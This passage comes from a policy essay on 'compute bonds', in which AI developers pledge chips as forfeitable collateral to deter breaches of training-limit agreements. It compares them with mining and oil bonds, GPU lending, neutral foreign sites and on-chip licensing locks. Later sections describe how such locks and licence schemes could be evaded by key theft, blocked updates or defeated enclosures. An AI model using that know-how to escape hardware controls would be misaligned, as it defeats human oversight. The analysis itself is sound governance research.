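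| Minimum under the 2024 rule | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Clean-up cost for the median number of wells | $71,000 | $497,000 |
| Clean-up cost for the average number of wells | $994,000 | $4,686,000 |

The averages are far above the medians because some bonds cover very many wells. The 2024 minimums are enough for the median bond, but they cover only about 15% of the average cost for a lease and 11% for a state. They are also hard on small companies. The new bonds would cost over a quarter of Wyoming's operators more than a year's gross revenue, according to state figures in Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Oil And Gas Operators Cheer Delay Of Biden-Era 1,400% Bond Rate Hike* (2025). The state has created a $45 million pool to help them. Both problems come from setting the minimum by lease or by state. Setting it by well would lower the bond for an operator with two wells and greatly raise it for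 one with two hundred.

The higher minimums may not last. They already apply to new leases, but the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases* gives operators with existing statewide bonds until 22 June 2027 to comply, a year longer than planned. The agency's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), a rule proposed in June 2026, would restore the old minimums of $10,000 and $25,000. The agency argues that high bonds tie up capital and discourage drilling, and that small operators struggle to get surety bonds because sureties want high premiums and a lot of collateral. It concedes that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to clean up, but expects its reviews every five years to identify the risky cases.

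GAO criticised these reviews in 2019. The BLM has since tightened them with standard risk scores and strict deadlines, so they may work better now. If they don't, average cover could fall back to its 2023 level. Taxpayers for Common Sense estimates that the bonds would then be about $6.2 billion short of the cost of cleaning up the wells now producing on federal land. The proposal appears to be still pending after public comments closed on 24 August 2026.

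### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Coal mining law is stricter about the amount. A coal company must restore the land it mines, and its bond must be large enough to complete the restoration if the company fails to. But the law also lets states accept a *self-bond*, which GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) describes as a guarantee based on the company's own finances, with no collateral and no other company behind it. Of the industries covered by GAO's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2016), including oil, gas, wind and solar power, only surface coal mining could use self-bonds.

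America's three biggest coal producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt between August 2015 and April 2016. They had promised $2.3 billion of clean-up through self-bonds, according to the West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *GAO Says Get Rid of Self Bonding*. If they had closed for good, those promises would have been claims on companies with no money. *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding*, from the campaign group Western Organization of Resource Councils, calls such a self-bond an "uncollectible 'I.O.U.'"

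Regulators could easily get a guarantee while a company was healthy and didn't need one. Later they could see trouble coming but could do little about it. Federal mining officials told GAO that if a company was already short of money, it might be hard to make it provide more without putting it out of business, EHS Daily Advisor reported.

Taxpayers avoided most of the cost because regulators required the bankrupt companies to replace their self-bonds with safer guarantees before they could go back to mining. Self-bonds across the country fell from $3.86 billion in mid-2016 to nearly $1 billion, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'*. Regulators had leverage because the companies wanted to stay in business. They would have had none over a company that was closing down.

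GAO asked Congress to end self-bonding. That would require changing the law, which now lets states decide whether to allow it, according to the GAO report. GAO found that companies' finances had become harder to assess and that safer guarantees were no harder to obtain, according to Wyoming Public Media (2018). The bankruptcies also revealed a shared risk, because all three companies depended on demand for coal and their guarantees became doubtful within the same eight months.

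### Cash, disputes and unfair seizure

Economists had foreseen some of these difficulties. In 1990 Costanza and Perrings recommended environmental bonds for companies whose innovations might do harm that nobody could yet predict. Frontier AI developers are in roughly the same position. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy replied in *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (working paper 1991, journal article 1993), using research on workers' deposits to identify three limits: the company may not have the cash, the two sides may disagree about whether it has done what it promised, and whoever benefits from a forfeiture may be tempted to seize the bond unfairly.

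The small operators in Wyoming are a clear case of the first limit. Parties can dispute performance even when the obligation concerns a physical site such as a well. The BLM's standard for restored land is a condition "equal to or closely approximating" the original, and a company and an inspector could easily disagree about what is close enough.

Unfair seizure seems to have been much less of a problem. One likely reason is that an agency that seizes a bond also takes on the clean-up, so it would lose money by seizing $3,900 and then doing $71,000 of work. In most of the recorded failures, officials asked for too little or hesitated to press a weak company. Officials do collect bonds, though. GAO counted more than 450 coal bonds forfeited between July 2007 and June 2016, according to *Taxpayer exposure to U.S. coal reclamation costs run deep*, an analysis by the energy finance institute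 IEEFA.

A rival AI developer would have no clean-up to pay for, so the third limit could be far more serious for a compute bond than it has been for mines.

Sureties and independent inspectors partly answer these objections. A company that can't set aside the whole amount can pay a surety a premium instead. The surety's money is then at risk, so it has a reason to examine the company and to turn away bad prospects. An inspector who gains nothing from a forfeiture can settle disputes over performance and makes an unfair seizure less likely. Sureties backed 76% of US coal clean-up guarantees in 2017, or about $8 billion.

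But sureties are least helpful to the companies shortest of cash, because they require collateral from weak companies. Sureties can also fail, and IEEFA notes that GAO questioned whether they could meet their obligations in a sharper downturn, when many coal companies might default together. The sums are also small by AI standards. All the clean-up guarantees for US coal mines came to $10.2 billion in 2017, while the invented example in the last section needed a bond of about $41.7 billion from one developer.

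A surety would also have to recover its money from a developer that cheated. Otherwise cheating would cost the developer little more than the premium, and the bond would provide compensation without deterring cheating.

### From mines to training runs

Bonds that are too small would do even less for an AI agreement than they have done for oil wells. A bond worth 5% of a clean-up still pays for 5% of it, but a bond worth 5% of the gain from cheating would do little to deter a developer. In the earlier example, the developer gains $20 billion by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught. With a $1 billion bond, its expected loss would be $500 million, leaving it $19.5 billion ahead on average. The oil record also suggests that the parties should write increases into the agreement at the start, since the BLM had the power to ask for larger bonds for decades and rarely used it.

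The AI equivalent of a self-bond would be a developer's promise to pay a large penalty out of its own funds, or a "pledge" of chips that stayed entirely under its control. A developer that had spent everything on a race it was losing could default on the penalty or keep using the chips. Pledged chips improve on a coal company's self-bond only if someone else can actually take them away.

The biggest difference is that a mine is easier to inspect than a training run. A mine stays at the location on its permit, and an inspector who misses an unfilled pit one year can still find it the next. A training run can take place in any building with enough chips, and the chips can go back to ordinary work afterward. The run leaves behind mainly a model and some records, all held by the developer. Misconduct is easier to detect on Ethereum, a blockchain whose operators forfeit deposits for certain kinds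 of misconduct, because it leaves signed messages that anyone can check.

People don't always act on violations they can see, as the almost 2,300 idle wells show, but visible violations can be deterred with a smaller bond. If the BLM were certain to find every abandoned well and collect the bond, $71,000 would be enough to remove the gain from abandoning an average one. If it could find only one in ten, the bond would have to be $710,000. Nobody yet knows which of these cases a secret training run would more closely resemble.

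## What is compute worth as collateral, and would another asset serve better?

A lender cares about a pledged chip's resale price and the rent it could earn, but a compute bond depends mainly on the chip's value to the developer that would lose it.

Even the resale price is uncertain. The broadest public record of used sales of GPUs (the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells) covers only 10,911 units, sold over three years for $26.3 million in total, according to Data Gravity's history of lending against GPUs, *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026). Market estimates suggest that a cluster two or three years old is worth 50–70% of its original price if the buyer takes it over while it is running, but might fetch 30–50% if the seller has to dismantle it in a hurry.

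Rents are easier to observe, but they swing widely. An hour on one chip cost about $8 in early 2024, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) gives a price of about $4 an hour for the GB300, a newer Nvidia chip, on a six-year contract. At that price, the 20,000 chips in the made-up case would earn about $700 million a year, or $4.2 billion over six years, before running costs. The earlier example, in which a developer could gain $20 billion by cheating, required a bond of about $41.7 billion. Measured by rent alone, a bond of that size would take nearly 200,000 chips.

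Losing a chip probably costs a developer more than the rent. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion of revenue, or about $2.07 for every dollar of compute. On this measure, losing a dollar's worth of compute would leave Anthropic about $1.07 worse off if it could stop paying the rent, and $2.07 worse off if it still owed it. These figures are averages, and a developer that lost only a few chips would lose less per chip because it would drop its least profitable work first. They also leave out any research the chips would have made possible.

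The loss also depends on how fast the developer could replace the chips. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it and has told investors that customers want more than it can supply, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from the chips Anthropic rents from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in spare capacity, reworked systems and slower service. In a close race, the months lost to replacing chips might hurt the developer more than the expense.

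### Precious to the giver, useless to the holder

Williamson argued that a good hostage is valuable to the party that gives it but of little use to the party that holds it. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage should send the plainer one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

Chips are valuable to the developer, but also to almost anyone who might hold them as collateral. A rival could train models on them, and a neutral host could rent them out for hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The temptation to keep them raises the risk of wrongful forfeiture, and the earlier arithmetic showed that a bond works only if that risk is small.

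A seized cluster is worth less to its new holder than to the developer that was running it. In *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, McNulty (2026) describes a $5 billion loan to the developer xAI. If xAI defaults, the lenders may take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis, and rent it out until they have recovered their money. McNulty questions whether they would want to, because about 9% of modern data-centre GPUs fail each year and a cluster's value depends partly on whether "the team that knows its quirks is still there". This loss of value is bad for a lender, but it suits a compute bond, because the pledger should lose more from a seizure than the holder gains.

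Requiring the custodian to destroy forfeited chips would widen the gap between their value to the pledger and their value to the holder, provided that the custodian obeyed. A lock that only the pledger could open would be better still, because the chips would be useless to the holder from the start. Williamson observed that credible commitments mostly accompany specialised investments that are hard to reverse. Google's custom AI chips, called TPUs, would therefore probably make better collateral than Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies have the software to use them well.

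### What lenders have learned

Data Gravity counts more than $20 billion of announced loans secured on GPUs. Two investment firms, Magnetar and Blackstone, set the pattern in August 2023 by leading a $2.3 billion loan to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. A separate company held the chips and the customers' rental contracts. If all went well, payments under those contracts would clear the whole debt before the chips became obsolete, and the lenders would never have to sell a used GPU. The lenders still charged about 11–14% interest.

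By March 2026 CoreWeave could borrow $8.5 billion at about 5.9%, backed by a contract with Meta, whose credit is strong. It paid 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate on that loan, and 4.5 to 5.5 points above it on later loans backed by customers with weaker credit or by shorter contracts. The hardware was broadly the same, so the lenders were mainly judging whether the customer would pay.

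Nishball and colleagues describe the same practice across the market. Lenders want a long contract with a financially strong company, or a guarantee from one, and they look for income of at least 1.3 times the payments due. The loan is then usually 70–80% of the equipment's value. But lenders seem reluctant to rely on that value. Data Gravity searched CoreWeave's newest loan agreement and found no mention of an appraisal, a residual value or a loan-to-value ratio.

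Nvidia is also cautious about guaranteeing the future price of its own chips. In August 2026 it filed a guarantee of up to $105 billion for data centres that the developer SB Energy is building for OpenAI. The guarantee covers the buildings and power supply but excludes Nvidia's equipment. Banks and investors appear to value Nvidia's chips and the infrastructure around them at less than the company does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026).

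Estimates of how long the chips stay useful vary just as much. CoreWeave spreads their cost over six years, while its competitor Nebius spreads the cost of identical hardware over four. The sceptical investors Jim Chanos and Michael Burry think the true economic life is two or three years. Better evidence will come from 2027, when the first generation of rental contracts starts to expire. If customers don't renew, lenders will find out what used chips are worth.

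Lenders' experience with chips is a good reason not to fix the bond in dollars. If experts can't agree whether a chip lasts three years or six, the parties to an AI agreement would argue constantly about whether the bond was still large enough. They could avoid most of these arguments by fixing the bond in units of computing power. Lenders have learned little, however, about how much a developer would suffer without its chips.

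Chips have one advantage over an asset with a steadier price. If demand for AI collapsed, pledged chips would lose value, but winning the AI race would also be worth less. Both values would probably rise if demand soared. The bond's value would therefore adjust somewhat to the temptation to break the agreement, although the two might not change at the same rate.

### Chips that developers use but don't own

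Anthropic couldn't pledge most of the chips it uses, because other companies own them. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. By November its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, totaled $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

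In June 2026 the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced that it was leading one such arrangement, a $35 billion financing, alongside Blackstone and several banks. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the debt at $34.5 billion. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, borrows the money in about 16 stages and buys TPU systems as they arrive. The systems will together draw more than 1 gigawatt (GW) of electrical power, a common measure of AI cluster size. AI XPV owns the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders.

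If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale. Broadcom then covers shortfalls on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt, which Broadcom backs. They demanded 8.5% on the last $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not back and which the borrower, AI XPV, repays only after the rest. The same racks secure both parts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom is also financing the rent, at 9% interest that compounds instead of being paid in cash as it accrues.

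Anthropic could still pledge its right to use these systems by agreeing in advance that AI XPV must cut off its access if an adjudicator found that Anthropic had broken the agreement. If Anthropic still owed the rent after losing access, the penalty would be harsher than losing chips it had already paid for. But the lenders and Broadcom would have to consent, and they would have good reason to refuse, because Anthropic would be less able to pay for the chips if it couldn't use them.

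Anthropic also rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which compete with it. Under the terms PitchBook described, either side could end the SpaceX arrangement with 90 days' notice. Rivals can therefore already take away some of Anthropic's compute, although no agreement about AI development governs when they do so. Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on these suppliers through its Anthropic Direct programme, but Forlini reports that the programme also relies on leases, with $125.2 billion of rent over five years.

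Google and Meta are better placed to pledge their own chips. According to Nishball and colleagues, the largest technology companies paid for most of the early build-out from their own cash flow, though they have recently begun to borrow. An agreement that accepted only chips a developer owned outright would therefore be much easier for Google to join than for Anthropic. If developers pledged their access to compute instead, Google might have to cut off a competitor's access, and that competitor would want someone other than Google to decide whether to do so.

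### How a pledge loses its force

A pledge made today has to deter a developer years from now, when it may have far more resources and far more to gain by cheating. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*.

Chips have their own version of this problem, *dilution*. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power, pledges 20 of them and doubles its total stock every year. After three years, the pledge has fallen from 20% of the stock to 2.5%.

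| | Total stock | Pledged | Share pledged | How far losing the pledge would set the developer back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 20 | 20% | 118 days |
| After 1 year | 200 | 20 | 10% | 55 days |
| After 2 years | 400 | 20 | 5% | 27 days |
| After 3 years | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 13 days |

The last column converts the loss into time. If a developer with 800 units lost 20, it would have 780 left, which is what it had 13 days earlier.

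Anthropic's actual growth may not be much slower. Peterson (2026), an analyst at 22V Research, estimates that its compute will grow from 2 GW at the beginning of 2026 to over 30 GW by the end of the decade, or about 72% a year over five years. At that rate, a pledge that starts at 20% of its compute would fall to 3.9% after three years and 1.3% after five. Its computing capacity should grow faster than these power figures, because newer chips generally do more computation per watt.

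A smaller share wouldn't weaken the deterrent if cheating were still worth $20 billion to the developer and the pledged chips were still worth $45 billion. But chips lose value as they age. If the pledge lost value evenly over four years, as in Nebius's accounts, it would fall below the required $41.7 billion in less than four months. On CoreWeave's six-year schedule, it would take a little over five months. These schedules measure accounting value, and a developer short of compute might value an old chip much more highly. The rise in rents between October 2025 and March 2026 also shows that chips don't lose value steadily.

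The gain from cheating may also grow. If it doubled every year along with the developer's stock, it would reach $160 billion after three years, and the minimum bond would rise to about $333 billion. A fixed pledge would then be far too small even if the chips never aged.

### Keeping the pledge up to size

Patell and Guest suggest that a country's pledge could increase as its economy grows. A developer whose stock of compute doubles every year would have to increase its pledge from 20 units to 160 in three years to keep it at 20% of the stock. That means handing over 140 more units, seven times its original pledge.

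The developer could refuse to top up the pledge. The agreement could treat a missed top-up as a violation that forfeits the existing pledge, but this only works while that pledge is still large enough for its loss to hurt the developer. More frequent top-ups help by keeping the pledge large. With yearly top-ups, it would shrink from 20% to 10% of the stock before each one, whereas with monthly top-ups it would never fall below about 18.9%.

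If the pledge is set as a share of the developer's chips from the start, the parties don't have to renegotiate its size. The developer would hand over a fifth of its existing chips and a fifth of each delivery. In the example, it receives 100, 200 and 400 new units over three years, and a fifth of those makes up the 140. But somebody has to know how many chips the developer has. A developer that hid half its chips would have pledged only 10% of them while appearing to comply.

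A developer could also pledge chips it hasn't received yet, by agreeing that suppliers must divert or cancel part of its orders if it breaks the agreement. In the example, a fifth of the next two years' deliveries is 60 units, three times the original pledge, and the developer would give up none of the compute it already uses. This might work like the leasing deals, where AI XPV buys Anthropic's systems in stages and could stop buying.

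But the supplier would lose a very large customer, and the threat of losing future deliveries doesn't restrain a developer that can finish the forbidden training run on the chips it already has. A pledge of future chips would therefore work best alongside a pledge of existing ones.

None of these methods fully solves the power shift problem. They make the pledge grow with the developer's compute, but the gain from cheating might grow much faster. If one training run could give a developer a decisive lead over everyone else, it might accept losing even a fifth of its chips.

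### Cash, shares, model weights and catastrophe bonds

Some other assets are easier to value or seize than chips. The table compares them, assuming the pledger loses the asset when it violates the agreement.

| Asset | Value to the pledger | Ease of seizure | Resistance to dilution | Does losing it slow the cheater? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High while compute is scarce | Hard unless someone else controls them | Poor if the amount is fixed, better if set as a share | Yes |
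| Cash | Certain | Easy once in escrow | Poor | Only if the developer is short of money |
| Company shares | High for shareholders | Easy once in escrow | Fairly good | Very little |
| Model weights | High at first | Easy to copy but hard to take away | Poor | No, though it helps rivals |
| AI catastrophe bond | Low, because investors bear the main loss | Easy, since the money is already set aside | Depends on new issues | No |

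Cash is the simplest collateral. Its value is undisputed, and an escrow agent can hold it without running a data centre or testing whether it still works. The difficulty is raising enough of it. A $41.7 billion deposit would be more than two and a half times Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. If Anthropic borrowed the money at the 9% it pays on the Broadcom notes, it would owe about $3.8 billion a year in interest, less whatever the deposit earned. Cash is also the asset most exposed to Patell and Guest's worry about growth. They suggest, speculatively, pledging things that powerful AI wouldn't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

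The value of shares adjusts to a developer's success much better than the value of compute does. If cheating made a developer twice as valuable, its pledged shares would also be worth twice as much, although the announcement of a violation might push their price down. But forfeiting the shares would hurt shareholders, who may not be the people deciding whether to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company controlled by the founders will hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no economic rights. Forfeiting ordinary shares would cost investors a lot of money without removing that control. Pledging the controlling share would put the founders' own power at risk, but whoever held it as collateral would be very tempted to declare a violation. States have no shares in themselves to pledge.

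Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would make a very poor hostage by Williamson's test. A rival could use them immediately, and a custodian would have to guard them from thieves. The pledger could keep a copy, so forfeiture would only end its exclusive use of the model. The weights would also lose value as newer models replaced them. And if the model was dangerous, giving it to somebody else would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

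In an AI catastrophe bond, unlike a bond posted as collateral, the money at risk belongs to investors rather than the developer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that investors put up money to cover specified AI disasters. The developer would pay them an estimated 10–14% of that money each year, and they would lose some or all of it if a disaster occurred. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the scheme could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The upper figure is only 1.2% of the $41.7 billion bond in the example.

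The proposal gives developers some reason to be careful, because those with worse safety ratings would pay investors a higher return. But Anthropic spends $5.6 billion on compute in a quarter, so even doubling its $10 million payment would hardly affect its decisions. Catastrophe bonds could help compensate victims, but a developer could forfeit a compute bond as punishment for a violation before it harmed anyone.

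Losing chips is the only one of these penalties that directly reduces a developer's ability to keep training. A developer with willing investors could lose $10 billion in cash and carry on. Anthropic might find that harder than most, since EconoTimes reports that it had $70.7 billion of obligations due in the year after September 2026, but a richer company could absorb the loss. Taking chips also makes it easier for rivals that kept the agreement to catch up. But the cheater would keep any model it had already finished, and if its pledge had shrunk to 2.5% of its chips, losing them would set it back only about 13 days.

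## Who would hold the chips, and how could they be taken away?

A pledge of chips deters cheating only if someone else can stop the pledger from using them. The pledger could move its chips to a data centre in another country and use them remotely, or keep them at home behind a lock that someone else has to keep reopening. Work on a foreign data centre could start now, though nobody has publicly shown how to protect one from the most capable spies. Locks strong enough for chips at home are probably years away.

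### Chips in another country

In the made-up case, companies A and B each send 20,000 chips to a neutral country. Harack and colleagues describe a kind of neutrally run, jointly inspected site where several layers of checks control access, so that in normal operation nothing goes in or out unless both sides agree. To use such a site for a bond, A and B would agree in advance to let each other's ordinary traffic through, and each would then send work to its own chips from home. If an adjudicator found that A had broken the agreement, the operator would disconnect A's chips and cut their power.

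The host country could also shut the site down, whatever the contract said. Harack and colleagues compare the site to an embassy, which a foreign state guards but the host can still take by force. The host can also decide which people and equipment reach the site.

One suggestion for sites that handle very sensitive data is that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device with a memory, without the other's consent. That would be dangerous in a bond, because one company could destroy the other's chips without proving a violation. Giving each company this power over only its own chips would be safer. A company that destroys the chips it pledged imposes the penalty on itself, so the deterrent is as strong as before. The host also has less reason to seize the chips unfairly, because the pledger might destroy them.

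Neither company would want to ship all its chips first. A and B could instead move in the matching steps that Harack and colleagues suggest, each sending 2,000 chips at a time, with inspectors confirming that both batches had arrived before the next pair left. The gap would never exceed one batch. If B backed out after A had sent its fourth batch, A would have 8,000 chips abroad and B 6,000. But after the first exchange, each company would have only a tenth of its bond at stake, which isn't much of a deterrent, so the training limit would have to tighten as the bond grew or take effect only when the last batch arrived.

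### Why the pledger should keep using its chips

An indefinite pledge could be much cheaper if the pledger kept using the chips, as Patell and Guest propose. At a carrying cost of 8% a year, the $41.7 billion bond in the earlier example would cost the pledger $3.3 billion annually. If remote use cut the carrying cost to 2%, the annual cost would fall to about $0.8 billion.

Letting the developer keep using the chips also makes the penalty real. Even if the chips stay in escrow forever, they do useful work every day, which the developer loses only if it cheats. Cash locked up forever without interest would be lost whether or not the developer cheated, so seizing it would add no penalty.

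The chips would wear out, so an indefinite bond would need regular replacements. The new chips should arrive before the old ones leave, because otherwise a pledger could wait for the gap to violate the agreement.

### Recapture, seizure and attack

If a dominant state tried to take its chips back by force, the host could destroy them first, as Patell and Guest suggest, but only if it could do so quickly. Cutting the power is fast, but it leaves the chips intact for whoever captures the building.

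A lock that required regular permission from someone outside the country would help, because a pledger that captured the chips would have only a short time to use them. Harack and colleagues mention this sort of protection for stolen hardware and compare it to the devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. If the chips also needed the pledger's permission, they would be useless to a host that seized them. Combining a foreign site with such a lock looks like the best protection against seizure by either side.

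A company has no army to seize the chips, but its home government might pressure the host, or someone might quietly remove them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are small enough to smuggle, while some others, such as the Cerebras WSE-3, are much harder to steal.

The country guarding the chips could also use its position against their owner. Brookings warns that a country hosting a large share of American AI infrastructure could gain leverage over the United States in a diplomatic dispute, because moving it would be expensive. The host's laws might also let it force a company to disclose data or change how it operates.

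Harack and colleagues are less worried. They argue that a neutral site for checking computations gives its host little power, and that using several countries would reduce that power further. This is plausible for a small checking facility but much less so for a bond, which has to be valuable to work. If the chips were divided equally among four countries, each host could seize only a quarter of the bond. But any given chip wouldn't necessarily be less likely to be wrongfully seized, and there would be four sites to defend.

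The host also cannot promise to keep the site safe. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. Brookings reports structural damage, power cuts and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. A similar attack on the pledged chips would punish an honest pledger and leave it with nothing at stake until it replaced them. A rival that could hide its involvement might also benefit from such an attack. The agreement would therefore need to set a deadline for replacing the chips and specify whether the training limit applies in the meantime.

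Hackers might steal models from the site or try to trigger a shutdown. The site could reduce the risk of a triggered shutdown by having no remote shutdown command. Two officials from different countries would have to be in the building and shut it down together. This would be slower, but an operator that can cut the power by hand doesn't need an electronic command.

### Chips that stay at home

A government that sees chips as a strategic asset may not accept moving them abroad. The alternative is to leave them where they are and make their operation depend on a digital licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into three parts: a licence that permits a certain amount of work, a meter that tracks the work, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Intel On Demand, which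 requires customers to buy licences to unlock some functions of their chips, is a commercial precedent.

It might seem simpler to send the chip an "off" signal when its owner cheats. But the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission:

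1. A small circuit on the chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authority uses its secret key to sign a licence for that number and sends it back.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to the chip's allowance of operations.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the chip stops when none is left.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so the owner can't get a new allowance by restarting the chip.

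Petrie would put thousands of these circuits on each chip, and each circuit would control something the chip needs to work. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. The design covers how to enforce a licence, but Petrie deliberately leaves open who should grant it.

### Who should control the licences?

Harack and colleagues consider three possibilities. In one, the pledger issues its own licences while the verifier watches. The verifier can see what the pledger is doing, but the chips don't work as a bond because the pledger can leave the agreement and keep them all. In another, the verifier issues the licences, so a pledger that leaves can lose the use of its chips, but the verifier could also turn off an honest pledger's chips for its own reasons.

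The third possibility is to divide the power to issue licences among a group, using cryptography that produces a licence only when enough members take part. If every member must agree, each has a veto. Harack and colleagues point out that the places where members keep their keys then become a security liability for the pledger, because destroying one key would prevent any further licences.

An invented example shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose the pledger, its rival and three neutral countries have one vote each. The pledger always votes to license its own chips, and the rival always votes against. Each neutral country has a 5% chance each year of refusing an honest pledger, and an 80% chance of refusing a pledger after a proven violation. The remaining figures come from the earlier example, in which the verifier catches and proves half of all violations. A pledger that loses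 its licence loses its chips for good.

| Votes needed for a licence | Chance that an honest pledger loses its chips in a year | Chance that a proven cheat loses its chips | Does any bond work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | No |
| 4 of 5 | 14.3% | 99.2% | No |
| 3 of 5 | 0.7% | 89.6% | Yes, between $45.4bn and $57.3bn |
| 2 of 5 | 0.01% | 51.2% | No |

At a carrying cost of 8%, a simple majority is the only rule that works. If four votes are needed, a single mistaken neutral country can shut down an honest pledger. If two are needed, the pledger can escape punishment with the help of one friend. But 8% may be too high for chips that never leave home. At 2%, requiring two votes would also work, but the bond would have to be at least $78.2 billion.

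The example assumes that the neutral countries decide independently. If all three relied on the same faulty evidence or the same powerful ally, wrongful shutdowns would be much more common than the table suggests.

An outsider could abuse the licensing system without a vote. Petrie considers what would happen if someone stole the signing key, destroyed it, or cut the connection between the chips and the authority. A thief could issue unlimited licences, which would free the pledger from its bond. Destroying every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently. Petrie's countermeasures include splitting control of the key among several parties, keeping backups in different places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

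Licences that last several days would give everyone time to repair a broken connection, but would also give a cheat more time to use its chips. The previous section estimated that a bond of $41.7 billion might take nearly 200,000 chips. At 10^15 operations a second each, those chips could complete a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP in about 58 days. A three-month licence would therefore leave enough time after the verdict to finish the whole run, while a one-week licence would leave time for about 12% of it.

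### A chip that enforces an agreed rule

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a device called flexHEG, which is more selective than the crude penalty of refusing a licence. It adds a second, simpler chip, the *guarantee processor*, between the AI chip and the outside world. This chip can inspect the data and instructions passing between them. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys, and it could also be set to destroy the AI chip.

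The guarantee processor could report that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, while revealing nothing else about the model. It could also enforce a limit by stopping any training run that exceeded it. If this worked perfectly on every chip, nobody would need a bond to secure the limit. In practice some chips would lack the processor, and the threat of losing the chips that have it could discourage a developer from training on those that don't.

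Petrie and colleagues also describe *binding commitments*, in which owners irrevocably set their chips to follow a rule for a fixed period. Rivals could take turns committing part of their stock, much as A and B ship their chips in batches. They could also renew each commitment well before it expired, so that a party planning to leave would give the others some warning.

Someone has to be able to update the rules as AI changes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion report, suggests that a small group of major states could approve each update, which might last three months. The chips would lock down if no new update arrived. Requiring every state's approval would prevent one country from imposing rules that served only its own interests, but any of them could then coerce the others by refusing to sign.

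In the worst case, a state would secretly find a way around the locks on its own chips and then block every update, so that its rivals' chips stopped while its own kept running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes letting some fraction of the states, such as a majority, extend the existing rules when they can't agree on new ones. This would make it harder for one state to stop the others' chips by blocking updates, though its rivals would still be following rules that it had evaded.

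Some computation could remain available whatever the approving states decided. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It might cover small clusters of chips, or particular models that the states had already judged safe. The baseline would limit the damage from an unfair shutdown, but it would weaken the bond by the same amount, because a party that cheated would also keep that computation.

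### How strong does the lock have to be?

If a developer keeps a pledged chip on its own premises, the likely attacker is the developer itself, which has years of private access to the chip. Security researchers usually worry about outsiders attacking a chip's owner.

O'Gara and colleagues borrow a distinction between opponents who want to avoid discovery and opponents who don't care. A seal that shows signs of tampering can deter the first kind. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that tamper evidence should be the standard for AI hardware, as it is for nuclear inspections, because making chips impossible to tamper with is unrealistic. That seems right for verification, but a developer that has already forfeited its chips has little left to hide, and a broken seal won't stop it from using them. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*,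 Petrie and Aarne (2025) say that guarantees about future use need an enclosure that disables the chip when someone breaks in.

They think the best existing enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that states probably can defeat them. We don't know how much unlocking each additional chip would cost. If it cost $10,000, a developer could recover 20,000 chips for $200 million, which is 1% of a $20 billion gain from cheating. The lock only has to make unlocking an old chip cost more than buying a new one, since the developer might as well buy new chips at that point. A country that can't buy more chips would be willing to pay more to unlock those it has, so its locks would need to be stronger.

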